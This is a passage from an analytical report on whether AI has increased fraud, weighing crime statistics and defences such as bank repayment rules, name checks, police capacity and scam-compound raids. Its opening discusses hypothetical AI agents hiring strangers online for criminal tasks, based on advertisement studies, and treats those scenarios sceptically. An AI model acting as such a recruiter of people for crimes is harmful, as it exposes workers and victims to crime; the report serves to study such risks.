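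Few people got the work, either. Mehta and Deshkumar say that workers had filled 0.8% of the advertised places, though their own count of 295 out of 12,049 gives 2.4%. One of them followed an Instagram page as an advertisement required and was never paid. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. The site is new and may improve, and it now promises to hold payments until the work is approved, but workers who don't expect to be paid are unlikely to take risks for a stranger.

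Simple screening could also have caught most of the abuse. Seven rules, based on signs such as requests to create accounts or move the conversation to another app, flagged 52 advertisements, only one of which was harmless. However, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after reading the same advertisements, so the rules would probably do worse on new advertisements, especially once advertisers knew about them.

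Krook's criminal scenarios remain hypothetical, and Mehta and Deshkumar document advertisements, not crimes that hired workers completed. Human criminals could already hire strangers, so an agent mainly saves them recruiting time. If a courier charges $200 and recruiting him takes two hours at $10 an hour, an agent that recruits for free would save $20 of the $220 total but leave the courier's fee unchanged.

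Dividing up the work can hide its purpose only at some steps. A van driver may not know what the van is for, but someone told to break a window and bring out the jewellery will probably realise it is a theft. For that step, the offender needs a worker who is willing to commit a crime and can be trusted to hand over the goods. AI does not make such people easier to find, and offering more money may just attract people who intend to keep the jewellery.

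Strangers can also be police officers. Fortune (2023) reported on a man who applied for work as a killer through RentAHitman, a spoof website. He met an undercover officer in a Tennessee park and agreed to a $5,000 murder, and the FBI arrested him. An AI agent recruiting criminals would face a similar danger, because anyone it approached could be an officer or report it to the police. The risk would grow with the number of people it approached. If each had a 5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 did.

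## Do crime statistics show a rise caused by AI?

Americans reported losing five times as much money to internet crime in 2025 as in 2020. Most of that growth came after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the timing doesn't show that AI caused it. Losses were already climbing steeply before the release, and the agencies that count fraud rarely know whether an offender used AI.

### What Americans report

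The most quoted figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), an FBI service that collects victims' reports of online crime. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database of fraud reports from consumers and nearly 180 organisations. Its statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives the database's totals since 2020.

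| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change | Losses in the FTC database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | about $3 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | over $6 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | nearly $9 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | over $10 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $15.9 billion |

The two series agree closely, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the FBI passes IC3 complaints to the FTC's database. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

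Both agencies count only what people report. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 5.6%, complaints would rise by 17% with no extra crime. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts IC3 complaints at 859,532 in 2024, and they rose by the same 17% in 2025. Allowing for unreported fraud, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, almost 16 times the reported figure.

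### Britain, Australia and Singapore

A victim survey avoids the problem of unreported crime by asking a random sample of people what has happened to them. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) does this in the Crime Survey for England and Wales. ONS estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, up 31% from 3.2 million the year before.

Fraud was about as common before ChatGPT existed, so the rise of a million incidents in one year may not reflect an AI-driven surge. The survey estimated 3.7 million incidents in the year to March 2020 and 4.5 million in the year to March 2022, though the pandemic disrupted the survey and made the 2022 estimate less certain. Many of the 4.2 million frauds also probably involved little conversation. About 3 million of them caused a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. Full refunds are typical when card details are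 stolen, and an offender can use those details without speaking to the owner.

The ONS estimated 9.7 million incidents of headline crime in the year to June 2026, with no statistically significant change. Fraud makes up a large part of that total, so another 31% rise in fraud would probably have been visible, unless other crimes fell enough to hide it.

British banks record fraud on their customers' accounts, including small cases that nobody reports to the police. They lost £659.5 million to payment fraud in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Authorised payment fraud, where the offender has to persuade the victim to pay, rose by 22% to £316 million. Losses from unauthorised payments fell by 2%, and the number of cases fell by 17%.

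One would expect that difference if persuading victims now took less work. The longer trend fits that explanation less well, because authorised losses were higher in the first half of 2021, at £355 million, and the yearly total then fell until 2024, while language models were spreading fast. Better security on cards and online accounts can also push offenders from unauthorised payments towards authorised ones, even without AI.

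Cifas, a British non-profit organisation, runs a database of fraud cases filed by its members. Members filed over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for a first half, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). Filings for impersonation of real people rose, but filings for false identities fell by 35%. The fall is surprising because image generators have made false identities easier to create. Members may be seeing fewer false identities, or failing to notice the more convincing ones.

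In Australia, reported scam losses fell by about a third, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. Singapore's losses reached a record S$1.1 billion in 2024, but in the first half of 2025 they were 13% lower than a year earlier. Both governments credit their own policies. Offenders who target Australians can use the same AI models as those who target Americans, so cheaper labour alone can't explain why losses fell in Australia and rose in the United States. Cheaper labour may still have made Australian losses higher than they would otherwise have been.

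### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's first annual count of complaints that mention AI found 22,364 in 2025, or 2.2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total. The average loss was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. The annual tables have no comparable count for earlier years, so the share can't yet show a trend.

The label means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It is a poor measure of how often offenders used AI, because it wrongly includes some cases and misses others.

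A fake investment site can promise profits from an "AI trading bot" without using any AI. TRM Labs found that 17% of cryptocurrency scams with working websites claimed to sell AI products. Some victims also mention AI in their reports because they used a chatbot to investigate the scam. In the scam reports that TRM studied, the share mentioning AI had grown about 25-fold since 2022, but only 13-fold after TRM removed these victims' reports. The 13-fold figure still includes scams that only advertised AI.

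However, someone who receives a fluent message cannot tell who or what wrote it. Six percent of investment fraud complaints mention AI, which is a common sales pitch in that type of fraud. The share is 0.4% for phishing, where a language model's work is almost invisible, and 0.5% for business email compromise, in which an offender poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Whether a complaint mentions AI seems to depend on how noticeable the AI is to the victim.

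Evidence from scam compounds suggests that complaints could greatly undercount crimes involving AI. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them used ChatGPT every day. Yet complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of all investment fraud losses.

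The true share could therefore be lower or higher than 2.2%. If half of the labelled complaints involved no criminal use of AI, and offenders never used it in the rest of the million complaints, the share would be 1.1%. If they used it in a fifth of the unlabelled complaints instead, it would be 21%. The FBI treats the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion total for investment fraud as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most of the offenders hadn't used AI.

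Even if police correctly labelled every crime that involved AI, the statistics would not show how many of those crimes happened because of it. A worker in a scam compound who polishes a message with ChatGPT might have taken the same victim's money with a clumsier message.

Some estimates multiply the label's errors. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's losses by a factor of about seven to allow for unreported crime, and says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That is almost exactly seven times the $893 million recorded under the label, but the FBI had already counted those losses under investment fraud and other crimes, so the total already includes them.

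### Before and after ChatGPT

The simplest way to estimate AI's effect is to extend the trend from before November 2022 and compare it with what happened. Losses reported to the FBI rose by $6.1 billion between 2020 and 2022. If they had kept rising by the same dollar amount each year, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion less than the actual figure. If they had instead kept rising by the same percentage, 57% a year, they would have reached nearly $40 billion, almost twice the actual figure.

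So one could conclude from the same data either that AI added $1.4 billion to losses or that losses were $19 billion below the trend. Two years of growth, both during the pandemic, are too few to decide which trend to extend.

Scammers' use of cryptocurrency and social media also changed. Cryptocurrency, which makes it easier to cash out stolen money, featured in complaints worth $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of the losses reported to the FBI. Reported losses to scams that began on social media were eight times higher than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), while total losses in the FTC's database grew about fivefold. AI may have contributed to both increases by writing profiles and messages, but offenders would have followed their victims onto social media without it.

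Counts of messages show larger increases. In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported a 1,265% rise in malicious phishing emails since late 2022. The FBI received about 300,000 phishing complaints in both 2022 and 2023, then fewer than 200,000 in each of the next two years. SlashNext sells protection against phishing and counted what its own systems caught. Still, the two results can both be true, because in Herley's model attempts can multiply while the number of victims barely changes. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025 while the total fell by a third, which looks more like a change in reporting or classification than a change in crime.

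Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated whether people or AI had written the messages. They used emails from before ChatGPT's release as examples of human writing, then applied their detection software to later ones. By April 2025, the software attributed 51% of spam to AI, but only 14% of business email compromise. AI use was therefore higher in spam, where labour had never been much of a constraint. Replacing a million human-written spam emails with a million AI-written ones doesn't increase the number of offences.

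Comparing types of crime is a better test. If AI were driving the growth by reducing the human labour that conversation takes, offences that require a lot of conversation should have grown faster than the rest. The FBI's 2025 report compares types of crime only as far back as 2023, so the figures below can't show how each was growing before ChatGPT, but they cover two years in which models became much better and cheaper.

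| Type of crime | Conversation with victim | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Change | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | Much | 14,190 | 32,424 | +128% | $27,800 | $24,600 |
| Extortion | Some | 48,223 | 89,129 | +85% | $1,550 | $1,370 |
| Investment fraud | Much | 39,570 | 72,984 | +84% | $115,500 | $118,500 |
| Identity theft | Little | 19,778 | 31,675 | +60% | $6,400 | $5,900 |
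| Card and cheque fraud | Little | 13,718 | 18,774 | +37% | $12,700 | $15,100 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | Much | 17,823 | 23,159 | +30% | $36,600 | $40,100 |
| Technical-support fraud | Much | 37,560 | 47,794 | +27% | $24,600 | $44,700 |

The top three rows fit the prediction, but the bottom two don't. Romance and technical-support fraud take long conversations, yet complaints about them grew more slowly than complaints about stolen cards. This may be partly because the FBI gives each complaint a single type, so a victim of romance-baiting can be counted under investment fraud, but that can't explain technical support. Harassment and stalking complaints also more than doubled, from 9,587 to 21,557, though only 3.5% of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI.

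On balance, the comparison gives weak support to the idea that crime has increased because conversation now takes less human labour. The comparison would be more convincing if someone had sorted the offences by how much labour they require before looking at the results.

### TRM Labs' adoption index

TRM Labs' AI-in-Crime Adoption Index, which is meant to measure criminal use of AI, rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. The index covers four kinds of crime involving cryptocurrency: scams, hacking, ransomware and drug dealing. TRM scores each kind on how much of the known activity involves AI, how many stages of the crime use it, and how advanced that use is. It then combines the scores using weights it doesn't publish.

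Only the first of these scores, prevalence, measures how common AI is. With invented scores and equal weights, suppose prevalence stays at 10 while the score for the number of stages rises from 40 to 80 and the score for sophistication rises from 34 to 72. The index then rises from 28 to 54, although AI has become no more common. A single well-documented case, such as JadePuffer, can show AI at a new stage or in a more advanced form.

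Where TRM can't measure AI use directly, its experts judge the score. They count a capability for a given year only if a dated source shows that it existed by then. This sensibly guards against hindsight, but it also means the index can rise because security companies publish more. TRM also has a commercial interest in showing that the threat is growing.

Some of the figures published alongside the index are based on very few cases. Reported losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM warns that the starting figure was tiny and that one unusually large report accounted for much of the rise. The index is a reasonable summary of what TRM's experts think criminals can do with AI, but it does not measure how much crime AI has caused.

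### What cheaper labour should leave in the data

If AI has made criminal labour cheaper, the figures should show other changes besides a rising total, such as more attempts for each victim. TRM counted 164% more distinct romance-baiting scams over the past year, while losses to this kind of fraud reported to the FBI rose by 24% in 2025, from $5.8 billion to $7.2 billion. The faster growth in scams than in losses fits this prediction, but TRM may have become better at finding scams, and one group can run dozens of websites.

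The number of fraud reports to the FTC was stable in 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More attempts per victim should have lowered that share. But people who receive a suspicious text every day may stop reporting the ones they ignore, so complaints are a poor way to count failed attempts. Phone companies and email providers have much better records of attempts.

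Cheaper labour should also make smaller thefts worthwhile, but the average loss per complaint to the FBI rose from about $5,300 in 2020 to $20,700 in 2025. The FTC attributes most of the growth in its own total to a sharp increase in the number of people losing $100,000 or more. This is strong evidence that small frauds have not driven the rise in reported losses.

It is weaker evidence that small frauds haven't multiplied, because few people who lose $35 on garden furniture will report it to the FBI. The FTC's figures for 2024 may reflect a shift to smaller thefts. The number of reports was the same as the year before, but about 41% more people lost money while total losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss fell by about 11%. A change in which organisations sent in reports could also have lowered the average. Losses could also be large despite cheap labour if a shortage of mule accounts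 leads offenders to target richer victims.

A third possible sign is fraud spreading to new languages and countries. Workers in scam compounds already use ChatGPT to write in languages they don't speak, so fraud should grow faster in countries that language once protected than in English-speaking ones. The FBI received 5,764 complaints from Japan in 2025, the third most from any foreign country, and 4,106 from the United Kingdom. But these figures cover only one year, and many things affect whether people abroad complain to an American agency. A proper test would compare each country's own victim surveys over several years. The American and British totals don't separate frauds by the language the offender used.

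Conversations with victims who have doubts should also get longer. Published crime totals don't record the length of conversations, but messaging companies could measure it from accounts they have closed for fraud, and police could ask victims for the dates of the first message and the first payment. Longer conversations would be a more specific sign of cheap labour than higher losses, because a rise in share prices or a new way to send cryptocurrency could increase losses without giving offenders more time to talk.

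## Which defences weaken when attempts multiply

A defence can work well against 1,000 fraud attempts a day and badly against 10,000, even if the offenders are no cleverer. Whether a defence weakens as attempts multiply depends on what it relies on.

| What the defence relies on | Example | If attempts rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that software applies to every attempt | A bank delays every first payment to a new account | It stops the same share, so ten times as many frauds get through |
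| Staff time | Bank staff phone customers about suspicious payments | It stops about the same number, so the share falls |
| Attempts that look alike or contain obvious mistakes | A filter blocks texts that match known scams | It still stops copies but misses messages with new wording |
| Data from earlier attempts | Phone companies share numbers that people have reported | It may stop a larger share |

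Many systems combine these defences. A bank's software may apply fixed rules, learn from earlier frauds and pass doubtful payments to staff. When attempts multiply, staff time is the most likely to run short.

When a rule stops a constant share of attempts, more attempts mean more blocked attempts and more victims. A large number of blocked attempts is therefore poor evidence that a defence works. The British phone company Virgin Media O2 helped to block more than 168 million scam texts in two years, according to its chief executive's foreword to Skidmore's *A ‘victimless crime’?* (2025), but that figure doesn't include the scam texts that reached customers.

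### Checks that need people

Suppose a bank's fraud team can check 1,000 alerts a day, one alert in ten is a fraud, and the team catches 80% of the frauds among the alerts it checks. On a day with 1,000 alerts, it stops 80 frauds and 20 get through. If 10,000 alerts arrive and the team can't tell which to check first, it still stops about 80 frauds, but that is now only 8% of them, and 920 get through, 46 times as many as before.

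Better sorting can recover much of this loss. If software ranked the 10,000 alerts so that the top 1,000 contained 70% of the frauds, the same team would stop 56%. AI could also do some of the checking, since banks can use it as cheap labour just as offenders can.

Five large South Korean banks flagged 1.11 million suspected voice phishing transactions in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). They acted on 157,000 of these alerts, up from 125,000, but the share they acted on fell from 16% to 14%. Even so, they confirmed twice as many frauds, 8,760 compared with 4,343. The banks may have become better at choosing which alerts to act on, or more of the alerts may have been real frauds. The figures don't show how much fraud the banks missed, or whether a shortage of staff kept them from acting on more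 alerts.

### Police investigations and victim support

Police have far fewer people for this work. English and Welsh forces had 866 economic crime officers in March 2021, or 0.64% of their workforce, according to Skidmore. Even with the 300 extra officers the previous government planned, there would be about 3,500 frauds per officer, based on the national crime survey's estimate of 4.1 million frauds for 2024. Three forces had no officers dedicated to fraud, according to Police Professional's *New report calls for overhaul of fraud policing*. An academic told Skidmore that Lloyds Bank alone had 8,000 staff working on economic crime.

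The shortage existed before ChatGPT. Which?'s *Why are fraudsters getting away with it?* cites a 2019 review of the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which decides which reports to pass to police forces. The review found that the bureau could examine only about half of the 19,000 promising cases it received each month.

Very few fraud reports lead to a charge. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* gives 1,225,778 recorded frauds for the year to March 2025. The bureau referred 50,715 (4%) to police forces. That year 5,530 frauds, some from earlier years, ended in a charge or summons, equal to 0.45% of the recorded total. For other crimes with a victim, the share was 6.3%, according to *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), which has no newer fraud figures because the police are changing their reporting system.

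The comparison is a little unfair to the police, because banks and Cifas supplied three-quarters of the fraud records. But even if every charge had come from a victim's report, the share would still be below 2%.

If police could charge only 5,530 frauds a year and the number of frauds rose tenfold, the chance of a charge would fall to about one in 2,200. The effect on offenders would depend on who committed the extra frauds. If they were newcomers, each offender would be less likely to be charged. If existing offenders used software to defraud ten times as many people, the police would have the same number of people to catch, and each offender would leave more victims, accounts and messages to trace. The bureau can already combine hundreds of linked offences into one case.

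It is hard to tell from the latest figures whether police forces have reached their limit. Referrals doubled in a year, while the number of frauds that forces closed rose by only 3%. However, the Metropolitan Police accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the increase in referrals, and its total included one very large case. Charges rose by 49% in the same year, perhaps partly because the bureau had changed how it selected cases.

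More officers would help only up to a point, because about 70% of fraud against British victims comes from abroad or has some other international element. One academic told Skidmore that investigations would never solve the problem.

Supporting victims also takes staff time, and it can prevent crime because many victims are defrauded more than once. Skidmore cites estimates that between 18% and 42% of fraud victims had been victims before. The Police Foundation's *Victims of fraud in England suffer significant health challenges* (2026) reports clear gaps in support, based on a survey of hundreds of victims in two English police areas. If the number of victims rose but the number of support workers did not, each victim would get less help, while offenders could approach them again with less effort.

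### Raids on scam compounds

Police can raid a scam compound because it is hard to hide and slow to move. The O'Smach complex, on Cambodia's border with Thailand, covers about 197 acres and had around 10,000 workers, according to Wu's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026). A site like this needs dormitories, food, electricity and guards. A successful raid takes all of these from the operators at once, along with workers they spent weeks training, and it can free captives. People who get out can also describe what happened inside. Gressel and colleagues learned how the companies work mostly from survivors.

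Blackburn's *Cambodia shuts over 700 cyberscam locations over past year, government says* (2026) reports the government's statement in August 2026 that it had closed more than 700 scam centres in a year and detained nearly 30,000 suspects. The UN estimated in 2023 that the country had around 100,000 scam workers, so losing 30,000 would hurt the industry badly if it couldn't replace them. In February, a Cambodian minister claimed that scam activity had halved but didn't explain the calculation, according to The Star's *Cambodia claims its crackdown has halved online scam activity* (2026).

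Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), however, calls the interventions inadequate and ineffective, and Scherling's *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the whole region. Operators seem to have moved from large border compounds to smaller sites in towns and residential areas, where investigators have more trouble finding them, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Cambodia scam centres grow despite crackdown, Amnesty says*.

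A joint Korean and Cambodian police team has had clearer success. It detained 289 suspects in its first year, and reports of Koreans kidnapped or held in scam-related cases fell from 477 before its launch to 33 afterwards, according to The Korea Times' *Joint team of Korean, Cambodian police apprehends 289 scam suspects* (2026). But these reports cover only Koreans in Cambodia, and operators who avoid Koreans can recruit other people. VOD's *Scam Networks Turn to Young Cambodians as Crackdown Intensifies* reports that networks in the city of Sihanoukville are hiring local young people to replace foreign workers. They would have little reason to do this if software could already do the work.

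If software replaced the roughly 260 people who talked to targets in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, the other 40 could work from a few flats. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) mentions a compound with dozens of workers on the Isle of Man, so a group of that size doesn't need a lawless border region. Police who raided the flats would seize some laptops, but the operators could copy their software to another server the same day. The police would also lose a source of information, because the 260 workers would no longer be there to escape and report where they worked.

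Companies have so far automated only some of the work, though the researcher Ling Li told Fortune (2025) that language models might eventually take over the steps after first contact. Interpol officials said AI also helps scam centres switch quickly to new targets and locations, according to Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026). Replacing the workers completely would make raids much less useful, but would also remove the main reason for trafficking people into compounds.

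### Filters and shared reports

Once somebody has reported a scam text, a filter that recognises known messages can block the next million copies with almost no extra effort. It loses this advantage when software rewords every message. Most mobile phone scams in the Reddit study already varied in wording, so a filter that compares wording would miss many of them, though one that compares meaning might catch them. But offenders don't need AI to get round filters. According to the Home Office's strategy, they responded to spam filters by restructuring their texts and using different formats.

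Offenders can vary their wording more easily than their bank accounts and phone numbers. Suppose 5% of victims report the account they paid, and the bank closes it at the first report. On average, the account receives 20 payments before it closes, however many attempts the offender makes. An offender who wants to rob ten times as many people therefore needs ten times as many accounts. If 10% of victims report, each account receives only ten payments on average. Closing accounts works only if victims report quickly. A romance-baiting victim may believe in the investment for months, and the money has gone by the time they report it.

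The reports also have to reach someone who can use them. A police leader told Skidmore that social media companies know the story of a fraud while banks have the transactions, and that banks don't like to share data with each other. American police often send victims to the FBI or the FTC and file each scam as an isolated local case, according to R Street Institute's *Fraud and Scams—Part 1* (2026). When reports are separated like this, investigators may learn no more from a thousand of them than from one.

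Britain has committed £31 million to an Online Crime Centre that will combine data from police, intelligence agencies, banks, and phone and technology companies. The government published its plans before the centre was due to open in April 2026, so they contain no evidence on whether pooling the data reduces fraud.

### How many layers would be enough?

Organisations usually rely on several defences at once. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many more they would need if AI greatly increased the number of cyberattacks. In the model, each of *n* defences fails against a given attempt with probability *p*. If the defences fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

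*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

Lohn's example uses ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time. Against five attempts, the chance of a breach is about one in 1,000. Against five million, a breach is practically certain. But each extra defence lets through only 43% of the attempts that reach it, so the effect of adding more builds up quickly. When *L* is small, it is roughly *N* × *p*ⁿ, and the number of extra layers that would cancel a millionfold rise in attempts is

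ln(1,000,000)/ln(1/0.43) ≈ 16

The defender could instead keep ten layers and improve each one until it failed about 11% of the time.

In the model, variety matters as much as volume. Large automated attacks today mostly repeat one technique, so against any one target they usually all succeed or all fail. Five million copies are hardly more dangerous to that target than a single attempt. AI could make each attempt different, which would give the attacker five million separate chances.

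Attackers who remember how to get past each defence are much harder to stop, because they can defeat the defences one at a time. This takes an average of *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts, or only about 13 for the ten weak defences. Attackers who learned nothing would need about 4,600 attempts on average. Adding 16 more defences raises the average for attackers who learn to only about 34 failed attempts.

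The defender therefore has to catch such attackers before they finish. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The chance that even one attacker gets through all 15 is below 5%. But Lohn assumes that after catching an attacker, the defender repairs everything the attacker had broken. That assumption can fail for fraud, because a fraudster who loses an account can open another and still remember which story worked.

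### Why fraud is harder to stop with layers

Lohn wrote about attacks on computer systems, whose owners want to keep attackers out. A deceived victim, however, wants the payment to go through and may help the offender past each check. The Home Office's strategy gives the example of one-time passcodes, the short numbers banks send to customers' phones. When these became standard, offenders began persuading victims to reveal them.

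Suppose a bank uses a passcode, a warning screen and a phone call from staff, and each would stop half of all frauds. If they failed independently, one fraud in eight would get past all three. Now suppose instead that half the victims are completely convinced, so they read out the passcode, click through the warning and tell the bank that everything is fine. The other half have doubts and stop at the first check. Each check alone would still stop half of all frauds, but all three together would also stop only half, and a fourth check of the same kind would stop no more.

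The R Street Institute describes a 71-year-old Californian widower who exchanged messages with "Tina" every day for three months, then moved his entire $1 million retirement account into a fake investment. His stepdaughter recognised the scam only after the money had gone. Tina had not deceived the stepdaughter, who could have been an independent layer of defence if she had known about the payments in time. Other defences that don't depend on the victim's judgement, such as limits on the account that receives the money, can also be independent.

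Fraud also differs in what counts as success for the defender. A company may care most about keeping every attacker out, because one break-in can be a disaster. A government dealing with fraud already has millions of victims and wants to reduce that number. If the defences stay the same and the extra attempts are as effective as the old ones, the number of victims rises in proportion to attempts. Just to bring the number back to where it started after a thirtyfold rise, a new layer would have to stop 29 frauds in 30, or about 97%. Four independent layers like Lohn's would have nearly the same effect, but they are hard to find when the victim is helping the offender.

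Victims may increase by a smaller factor than attempts where offenders have already found many of the viable targets. In the earlier example based on Herley's cost model, with one viable target in 1,000, cheaper conversation raised attempts about 33-fold but victims only 2.7-fold. A new layer of defence that stopped 63% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed would cancel that increase, as long as offenders didn't try the same people again. With one viable target in 100,000, victims rose more than a hundredfold, so the new layer would have to stop over 99%.

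### Public warnings and training

Warnings and training are meant to help people protect themselves, and how well they work against AI depends on what they tell people to do. Advice to look for bad spelling or clumsy English was useful when many offenders wrote badly, but language models write fluently in dozens of languages. In May 2026, two senior members of the US Congress complained that scam messages were increasingly hard to recognise and that customers had to do too much of the detecting, according to the Associated Press (2026).

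Asking a stranger for a name and number also protects people less than it used to, since some models in Squire's marketplace test readily made them up. Advice about actions, such as calling the bank back on the number printed on the card and never reading out a passcode, should last longer because it is equally good whether the caller is a person or a machine.

The phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues suggests that such advice can work when the caller is AI software, since the strongest warning more than halved the share of participants who gave out confidential information. But participants read the warning as part of their instructions, whereas someone who sees a public advertisement may not get the fraudulent call until months later, when they are busy or frightened.

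The British government plans to extend its Stop! Think Fraud campaign to more types of fraud. It could test whether the campaign prevents losses by running it in different areas at different times and comparing how much money people lost. Surveys that ask whether people remember the advertisements would not show this.

Even effective training leaves people exposed if attempts become much more frequent. Suppose an untrained person falls for one attempt in 1,000 and training halves that rate. With 100 attempts a year, training cuts the annual risk of falling for at least one from about 10% to 5%. With 1,000 attempts, it cuts the risk from 63% to 39%, which is still about four times the untrained person's risk at 100 attempts. This assumes that every attempt is equally convincing and that people's behaviour doesn't change. Frequent attempts might teach some people to be more careful, and others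 might get so used to warnings that they stop reading them.

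## Defences at payments, accounts, phone networks and AI services

An offender who can use AI to hold a thousand conversations for a few dollars still has to reach people, get past their logins or persuade them to pay, and find an account to receive the money. Banks, phone companies and online platforms control most of these steps. AI companies control the software that generates the conversations, but only when offenders use their services.

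### Making banks repay victims

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay most customers tricked by a fraudster into sending money to another British account. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the repayment, which is capped at £85,000 per claim. Many large banks had already repaid victims under a voluntary code. But receiving banks had generally paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for money mules among their customers.

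The new rule gives receiving banks a financial reason to stop mule accounts. For example, if a mule account receives two payments of £2,000 and the receiving bank has to reimburse half the total, the bank loses £2,000, so it saves money if it can keep the account from opening for less than that. If AI let scammers talk to more people and ten times as many victims paid into the bank's mule accounts, its bill would rise tenfold, and so would the amount worth spending on prevention, whereas police budgets don't grow with crime in this way.

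The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made the rule and commissioned an outside evaluation of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of this kind of fraud was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The evaluation counted only frauds that victims reported within six months, because later reports were still coming in. It therefore shows little about romance-baiting and other investment frauds, which victims may take 18 months on average to report.

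The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no comparison group. Its main evidence that the rule reduced fraud is that the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures in 2023 would have tended to improve anyway, though probably not by as much as 94%. Interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said its chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the new liability, which it called "the main driver behind the investment". The rule probably caused a good part of the fall, but the exact share is unknown.

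According to Business Quarter, figures from the banks' trade body show that authorised payment fraud losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026. This seems to contradict the evaluation, but the rise may reflect older frauds, because the trade body counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim. A claim closed in early 2026 after an 18-month delay would concern a fraud from the second half of 2024, around the time the rule began. This explanation will get weaker every six months, and it will no longer be credible if losses are still rising in 2027.

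Offenders also seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses through international transfers nearly tripled, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began before the rule. After subtracting the extra £44 million to £56 million a year that payment firms spend on prevention and administration, Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million. If the rule also caused the whole rise in international fraud, and frauds that victims report late fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These estimates exclude victims' distress and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

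The rule does least to stop small frauds. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of low-value frauds such as sales of goods that never arrive. A bank may deduct up to £100 from each repayment, so a bank that deducts the full amount owes nothing to someone who loses £35 on garden furniture. Firms outside the old voluntary code made a deduction in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for firms inside it. Banks therefore have the weakest incentive to stop small frauds, which should benefit most from AI that can converse with victims at little cost.

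In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, so the prospect of getting their money back can't have made many people careless or led many to invent frauds, as some had feared. Over the first 18 months, according to PSR (2026), firms repaid 88% of the money lost in the cases they accepted as eligible, and rejected 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. But nearly a third of the 438,300 claims customers made fell outside the rule.

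### Name checks and delays

When a customer enters a new payee, most British banks compare the name the customer typed with the name on the account and warn about a mismatch. The check takes seconds and barely inconveniences honest customers. It helps against someone who poses as the tax office but collects the money through a mule's account. It doesn't help if the victim has already accepted an excuse for the mismatch, and a language model can invent excuses as easily as a person can. It also doesn't help on a marketplace, where the buyer expects to pay a stranger, if the fraudster gives the mule's real name.

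The effect of name checks on losses is hard to isolate. According to Frontier Economics, the largest banks adopted them from 2020, covering around 90% of transactions, so most of the benefit probably came before 2023. Smaller firms joined in 2023 and 2024, which may explain a little of the fall that the evaluation links to the repayment rule.

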